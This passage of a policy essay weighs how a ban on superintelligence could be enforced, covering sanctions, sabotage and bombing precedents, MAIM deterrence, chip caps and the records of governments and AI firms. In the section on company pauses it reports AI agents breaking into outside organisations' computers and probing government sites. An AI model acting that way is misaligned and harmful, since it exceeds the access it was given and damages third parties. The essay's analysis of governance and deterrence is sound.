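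This was a success, but it took more than eight years and didn't last. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

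North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, and North Korea has since tested five more bombs. Scher and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such penalties may be too weak to keep a determined state from leaving a treaty. The sanctions also came too late to prevent the first bomb. If sanctions came only after a state had built superintelligence, other states might be unable to impose them.

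### What sabotage and bombing have achieved

Sabotage and air strikes can work against a state that ignores sanctions, but only if the attacker knows where the project is. They have usually delayed nuclear programmes rather than ended them.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Iraqi scientists turned to secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

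The next attack used Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The attack had taken years to prepare, but Iran replaced the machines within months.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and after the attack they estimated nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but added only about six months to the estimate because Iran probably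 kept its enriched uranium. Two months into a new war that began on 28 February 2026, the estimate had not changed, partly because American forces were mostly attacking conventional targets.

The bombing also led Iran to shut inspectors out of the damaged sites. By November 2026 they had not entered them for more than 16 months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted its uranium. A deputy foreign minister said Iran would keep inspectors out until the war had ended permanently, and suggested that they probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked (AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026)). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses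 sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. The bombing therefore did lasting damage to the plants, but outsiders know less about the uranium than they did before.

Data centres are easier targets than enrichment plants. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that such buildings are hard to hide and that their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*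 (2026).

A strike like this could easily interrupt a training run within a 29-day breakout time. It would also hurt bystanders, as the Iranian attack did when it disrupted banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service. And it might not end the project. After the Iranian attack, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. A violator with spare chips elsewhere could likewise resume training there, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training.

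### Two proposals that rely on force

Yudkowsky and Soares support using force as a last resort to uphold a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that military action may be required if a state presses ahead despite international pressure, and that saving humanity would justify even a war if the violator escalated. They want the threat to be unmistakable so that nobody has to carry it out. If the United States, China, Russia and several other powers said they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, even a leader who thought the danger imaginary would probably not risk it.

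The 2025 strike on Iran has been cited as evidence that the world already enforces bans by force. It is good evidence that governments will use force against a weapons programme, but weaker evidence that force works.

Scher and colleagues include the same idea in their treaty and call it *protective actions*. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could seize chips, sabotage the work or bomb the site, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and end the action once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, though a government whose data centre had been bombed might not keep that promise.

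In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead of a ban. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it. Under their proposal, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

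The attacks would escalate. A state would first spy on the rival project, for instance by breaking into its staff's phones or messages. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply with malware, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect bombing to be unnecessary. They argue that this standoff already exists, because any state racing for dominance has to assume that a rival will disable its project. In their view, governments only need to recognise it.

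However, secret sabotage has a weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who blames a failed run on a bug will try again. Sabotage deters only if the developer knows that somebody attacked and will do so again, and that knowledge brings back the risk of retaliation.

### Objections to using force

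One objection to MAIM is that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. A government could start a war by mistakenly attacking a rival's data centre that was only running a customer-service program. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that thresholds are hard to set. They suggest inspections, partly by AI programs that would report only violations, an idea close to Shulman's.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, describes a related worry in the *Summary* of its AI governance research. States that gave up trying to dominate one another might still build very capable AI for economic reasons, and some of those systems could escape control. A treaty handles both problems better, because a limit of 10²⁴ operations applies whatever the purpose and lets each side know in advance what would provoke a response.

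People disagree about whether governments should spell out the threat. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he disagrees with Yudkowsky on this: "Certain things don't have to be said." He and his brother Edouard think a treaty is unrealistic but want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing a deal with China after some future AI disaster. Scher and colleagues prefer to be explicit, because a threat deters better when the other side understands it. An open threat leaves less room for miscalculation, but the leader who makes it may feel obliged to carry it out.

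**Nuclear escalation.** Every attack described above took place in a country without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence, if it worked, would slow both sides. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to hack or covertly sabotage, and that missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky accepted some risk of a nuclear exchange in order to prevent large training runs.

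Whether it is reasonable to bomb a data centre at the risk of nuclear war depends on how dangerous the forbidden training run is. Suppose the run has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike would then save 410 million lives in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill two billion people, the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of starting one is below about 20%. If the run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the limit falls to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that nuclear war would be horrific can disagree about bombing a data centre. The calculation also overstates the case for striking, because a strike that only delays a project for six months prevents nothing unless somebody uses the time.

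A state that expects an attack could build its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, that it could cost several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the construction or bribe the staff. Cooling it would also be difficult. These are good reasons to expect hardening to be slow, but a government might still try it. Iran's nuclear chief says his country built its underground sites because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the powers agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

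The threat of force also gives states a reason to hide data centres from inspectors. Scher and colleagues' treaty would pass everything the inspectors learn to the American and Chinese governments, the two best able to attack. A register of data centres would then also be a list of targets. Putting data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would save lives in an attack but wouldn't remove the owner's reason for secrecy.

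**Illegality.** The UN Charter forbids its members to threaten or use force against another state, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on the self-defence exception, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act first. But a training run is not an armed attack. Israel also claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

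A state that joined the treaty would at least have accepted in advance that force might be used against it. States outside the treaty would not have, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The safest legal route is for the Security Council to authorise force itself. It could do this against a smaller country if none of the five permanent members vetoed it, but each of them could block action against itself. People who expect extinction will think survival matters more than legality. But legality also has practical value, because allies are less likely to help with an illegal attack and other states are more likely to support its target.

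### If the United States or China broke the ban

The draft treaty depends on American and Chinese power to make everyone else comply, so a violation by either country is the hardest to punish. The treaty's council decides whether a member has broken the rules, but the United States and China can each veto that decision. If one of them broke the ban, the other could still take protective action on its own evidence, since the council reviews such actions only afterwards. The country that took the action could then veto any finding that it had acted wrongly.

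Economic pressure would hurt both sides. When the United States and China fought over trade in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic products, and the United States agreed to a truce. Other countries have some leverage, because advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan and the best machines for making them come from the Netherlands. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American protection, and a country that already had millions of chips could finish a training run long before it needed more.

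Using force would be extremely dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons until it tested its first bomb in October 1964. An American president would have far stronger reasons for restraint today, because China has a nuclear arsenal.

The most believable penalty for breaking the ban is that the other power would resume its own AI work. This would deter a government that feared a race, but not one that expected to win it. If a training run takes 29 days and the other power notices after three weeks, the violator will probably finish first.

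Scher and colleagues mention some ways to respond without attacking, but don't include them in their draft. Each side could install a switch in the other's data centres that would permanently shut them down. Or new chips could need regular approval from several countries, so a violator's chips would stop working if the others withheld it. Approval would be safer than a switch, because the chips would stop by default. The powers could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. All three methods could work within a month, but none would stop hidden chips, and reliable locks for chips don't exist yet.

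### Dismantling chips to gain time

The number of chips a state keeps largely determines how long its rivals have to respond. The next table is based on the assumptions that training the forbidden system takes 10²⁷ operations and that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second.

| What the violator has at the start | Approximate breakout time | Responses that might work in time |
|---|---|---|
| A million H100s under monitoring | 1 month | Remote shutdown, sabotage, force |
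| 100,000 H100s under monitoring | 10 months | The same, with more time for diplomacy |
| No AI chips, but factories that can make 100,000 in a year | 2 years | Export controls on parts, perhaps sanctions |
| No AI chips or factories | 10 years or more | All of them |

The first three figures are calculated from the assumptions. The last is Scher and colleagues' estimate for a world where governments had dismantled the chip industry as well as the chips. A new chip industry would also be easy to spot. Dismantling the industry would therefore let governments rely more on sanctions and less on bombs. It would also make a great power's violation less frightening, because a one-month head start matters little in a ten-year project.

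It would also be very expensive, since replacing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost around $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. People would lose most of the AI services they now use. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because they believe inspectors can track the chips and governments will act quickly when something goes wrong. The cases of Iran and North Korea are reasons to doubt that governments will act quickly.

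As a compromise, the treaty could limit how many chips each country may keep. The draft already lets the council cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. Under the same assumptions, a limit of about 79,000 H100s per country would keep the breakout time at one year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 26,000 after the first year, which would leave little for ordinary users. A cap would therefore also need a strict research ban. Without a cap or a research ban, members would have to be ready to disable a rival's data centres within weeks.

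## How governments, armed forces and AI companies have behaved

A ban would need governments that are willing to give up advanced AI themselves and to act against those that don't. If the military necessity objection is right, we would expect such governments to be hard to find. We would expect states to exempt their armed forces from any rules on AI, spend heavily on military AI, and reject binding limits on anything that might decide a war. The leading state would refuse to slow down, and its rivals would refuse any deal that kept them behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reason this way in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, where they attribute the growing American and Chinese investment in AI to the power it could give a state. AI companies face a similar temptation, so we would expect them to pause only briefly or only when their competitors do.

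The best evidence against the objection would be a leading state or company that accepted a limit against its own interests without knowing whether its rivals would follow. A speech in favour of restraint is much weaker evidence, because the speaker gives up nothing. A voluntary pause involves some sacrifice, but whoever started it can end it. A binding act is the strongest evidence, since a court or another government can enforce it.

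| Act | Kind | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law | Follow rules for civilian AI; purely military AI is exempt |
| US–China agreement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Joint statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, with no checks |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September 2026 | Voluntary steps | Nothing; each company could resume when it chose |
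| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | Statement | Nothing enforceable |
| US–China dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Announcement of talks | Meet again and set up a channel for incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bill | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Decision by consensus | Work for two years on an instrument that may not be binding |

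### Military exemptions and military demand

The European Union's AI Act, the only binding law in the table, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army later lent such a system to a hospital, the act would apply. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence altogether, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

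Both exemptions fit the prediction, but they also have a more ordinary legal explanation. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence from its remit since 1949. The drafters would have had great difficulty including military AI even if Europe's armed forces had wanted them to. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence about AI in particular. Governments that wanted to restrict military AI would have to do it outside these two institutions.

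Meanwhile, armed forces have been buying AI. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vehicles within two years to counter China's larger numbers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans and surveillance data into its Claude model, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. If the allegation is true, some Chinese officers or engineers were willing to disclose secrets in order to use a rival's AI.

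All of this is demand for tools that follow orders. It suggests that armies would resist a ban that covered the models they already use, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they want a superintelligence.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed military AI most fully in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human control. The talks have gone on for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

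The convention's members met in Geneva the next month. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. After arguing through the night, the members agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument. Experts would recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate".

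This is good evidence for the objection, because the countries that resisted binding rules included some with the most to gain from the weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and the result reflects the wishes of the most reluctant. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the same forum in the 1990s. Sympathetic governments then negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That was worthwhile for landmines, which many smaller armies used, but it would achieve little for superintelligence, because the countries with the chips would not sign.

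Ukraine is an exception. It was among the states that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it was fighting a war in which autonomous weapons were becoming more important. A country in that position should be among the last to accept limits. However, its support may not have committed it to anything, since everyone could expect Russia to object.

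Compliance with a ban on the weapons discussed in these talks would also be unusually hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a soldier could change the software in minutes. A government might reject a ban on such weapons for that reason, yet accept one on large training runs.

### What the United States and China have said to each other

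American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in California in 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese delegates were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage.

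These accounts are mostly American, and the Chinese complaint had a basis. The United States was restricting China's supply of chips, and a proposal to limit AI as well would have looked like another restriction. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which shows that they can settle something about AI without inspections. But the agreement probably required neither side to give up much, because few governments want to let a machine start a nuclear war.

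Interest revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computers, but the American position on slowing down did not change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown on 12 September, and President Trump rejected it, saying "We're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI wins." Ten days later he told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. His response is what we would expect from a leader who is ahead if the objection is right.

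Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for a line for reporting AI incidents, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In that name, "super intelligence" means AI. Trump had just told the UN that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's statement called it an AI dialogue.

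Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Amodei's appeal for a slowdown did nothing to calm this fear, since he also wanted to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China. China already has only an estimated seventh of America's computing power, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown a ploy.

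In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. According to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), China has repeatedly refused to join a new nuclear arms control agreement with the United States and Russia, while insisting that it doesn't want an arms race. It has far fewer warheads than either country. In both cases the weaker party objects to the terms, and more inspectors wouldn't change that.

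Opinion in China may still be changing. The Korea Times, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Center thinks Chinese leaders now speak more openly about the risks, but that they may also see American hesitation as a chance to sell Chinese models around the world.

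Other countries have been more willing to speak up. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, lists appeals made at the UN during one week in September. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council. Countries that don't build frontier models give up little by asking others to slow down, so these appeals are a weak test of the objection. They do show that a ban would have supporters if the two leading powers wanted one.

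### Pledges and pauses by AI companies

Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 is some of the clearest evidence that competition overrides restraint. Its founders had left OpenAI largely because they wanted to take safety more seriously. Its safety policy had committed it to stop developing more dangerous models if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February removed that commitment. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

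Anthropic later wrote publicly about the need for a global slowdown. In Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties*, the campaigner Tristan Harris says the difficulty is that a laboratory that slows down while China carries on merely gives up its lead. A company in the assurance game, which would stop if the others did, would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it and then keep going.

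Both leading companies stopped some work that summer after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training on tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI also paused other training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

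These pauses contradict the simplest version of the objection, because neither company waited for a treaty or for proof that its rivals had stopped. But the companies gave up much less than they would under a ban, which would require them to abandon the product. Two weeks is about 8% of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues credit to American companies. The companies also had selfish reasons to repair systems that were attacking outsiders, since another breach could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. A company that stops to fix a fault expects to continue afterwards, and by November both had released new flagship models.

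Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company can see dangerous work before release, which makes this promise more useful than another statement of concern. But the commitments are voluntary, and a trusted American evaluator would reassure a Chinese official much less than a Chinese inspector would.

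Amodei has also asked for rules that his company could not drop. According to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*, he proposed compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, with legal authority to block a release. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would solve the problem that led it to weaken its own policy. Rich companies could comply with it more easily than small ones, so the proposal partly serves Anthropic's interests.

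Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in a November warning that the industry should take "meaningfully different actions", but the warning committed Meta to little. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

### The superintelligence bill after the elections

A binding American ban with no guarantee that China would follow would be strong evidence against the objection. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill for such a ban in September, but the Los Angeles Times noted that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The federal government's main new measure at that point was a June 2026 executive order that set up a process for companies to share frontier models with officials before release. The process is voluntary, according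 to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. Sanders asked the "new Democratic majority" to pass a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said it could not wait until 2027. The bills were still in committee after the elections, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. They would then need a majority in each chamber, most likely 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A superintelligence ban is therefore unlikely to become American law before January 2029 unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

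The elections are also a poor guide to what voters think about superintelligence. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. These votes could slow construction, but voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

### Why negotiators doubt a treaty, and what Trager would do instead

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed leading arms control negotiators in 2026 and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not exist today.

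The US Senate is an obstacle to any treaty because approval requires two thirds of the senators voting. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban by 51 to 48 in 1999. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can then abandon it as easily as Donald Trump did. This difficulty has little to do with military necessity and would remain even if every senator trusted the inspectors, because more than a third might dislike the terms or the president.

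The Harris brothers' forecast also assumes that nothing dramatic happens, though they expect an AI accident that kills many people, after which Trump would deal with Xi directly. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai likewise told The Economist that concrete steps might need "some accident or crisis". The Cuban missile crisis is a loose precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of it. But leaders acting quickly would have to use whatever verification was ready, and little would be if the Harrises are right.

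Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a layered process rather than a single arms control treaty. It expects the process to take at least one to two years, partly because neither government has settled on a body to evaluate frontier AI. In China, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a claim to that role.

Robert Trager of Oxford University, who worked with Emery-Xu on the 2024 study of international governance, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In an essay for Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, which no parliament had to ratify. It has grown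 from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

The proposed body would work in roughly the same way:

1. Members agree on safety standards, for instance that companies must accept outside testing, or that AI may improve itself only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law.
3. The body publishes which countries meet the standards and which do not.
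4. Members stop trading AI products, chips and chipmaking equipment with the countries that fail.

The body would not send international inspectors to companies. It could read countries' laws, which are public, and receive data from the firms that supply computing power. Trager argues that the United States and China are likely to join, especially if their trading partners do. Exclusion could be a considerable threat, because the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all supply things that AI companies need.

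The plan avoids both problems the Harrises raise because it needs neither Senate ratification nor unfinished devices. It also answers the Chinese complaint better than a list of American demands would, if China helps write the standards. AI executives have asked for a standards body too, but Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* quotes one who wanted it to be "U.S.-led", which would probably confirm Chinese officials' fears.

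Standards without inspectors work much better for careless companies than for determined states. Other countries can read a law that forbids a government's companies from doing dangerous work, but they cannot tell from it what that government's army is doing in a secret data centre. Most governments also want to stop money laundering, whereas the military necessity objection concerns governments that want the banned AI for themselves. And the Financial Action Task Force has been lenient with great powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put the country on its blacklist with North Korea and Iran. A similar body for AI could make development safer and get officials used to sharing information, but it could not enforce a ban on superintelligence against the United States or China.

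### What refusal without inspection can't reveal

No government has yet had the chance to accept or reject a ban on superintelligence with thorough inspections. Every refusal so far came when a rival could have cheated with little risk of being caught, so a government that refused may oppose any ban, or it may be willing to accept one with thorough inspections.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, a leader who sees a 10% chance of disaster should keep a ban only if the chance of a secret rival project is below about 12%. If he now puts that chance at 50%, he refuses the ban, but he would accept it if inspectors could bring the chance down to 5%. A second leader, who thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe and wants to win, refuses in both situations unless the penalties for cheating are heavy. Today, without such inspections, the two leaders behave the same way.

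Further refusals therefore teach an observer very little. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the two attitudes equally likely, and expects the first leader to refuse an uninspected ban 90% of the time and the second always to refuse. After one refusal, the probability that the leader is of the second kind rises only from 50% to

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

If the leader then rejected a ban with good inspections, which the first kind of leader would do perhaps 20% of the time, the probability would rise to about 85%. These percentages are invented, but an offer of strong inspections would be a far better test than another speech at the UN. The test would still be flawed because, as Iraq showed, a government may turn inspectors away for fear of what else they will see.

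The reasons leaders give for refusing are a little more informative than the refusals, and they are discouraging. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead and Chinese officials complained of containment, but neither reason is about cheating. Some American commentators would reject verification even if it were available. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China but never accepting binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". Still, nobody with power has offered leaders a ban, so they have had little reason to discuss how to check one, and what they tell voters may differ from what they would accept in private.

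Restraint without inspection is also ambiguous evidence about whether a verified ban would achieve much more. The 2024 nuclear weapons agreement and the companies' pauses took place although nobody could check them, but both required little sacrifice. People often keep promises of that kind but would break them if they had enough to gain. For example, an army that accepts human control of its missiles may still refuse to give up the AI that finds its targets.

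The two governments could learn more without first agreeing on a ban. Each could let the other's technicians test chip-counting or sealed recording equipment at one ordinary civilian data centre, where little of military value is at stake. If they could not manage even that, there would be much less reason to think that inspection would change their minds.
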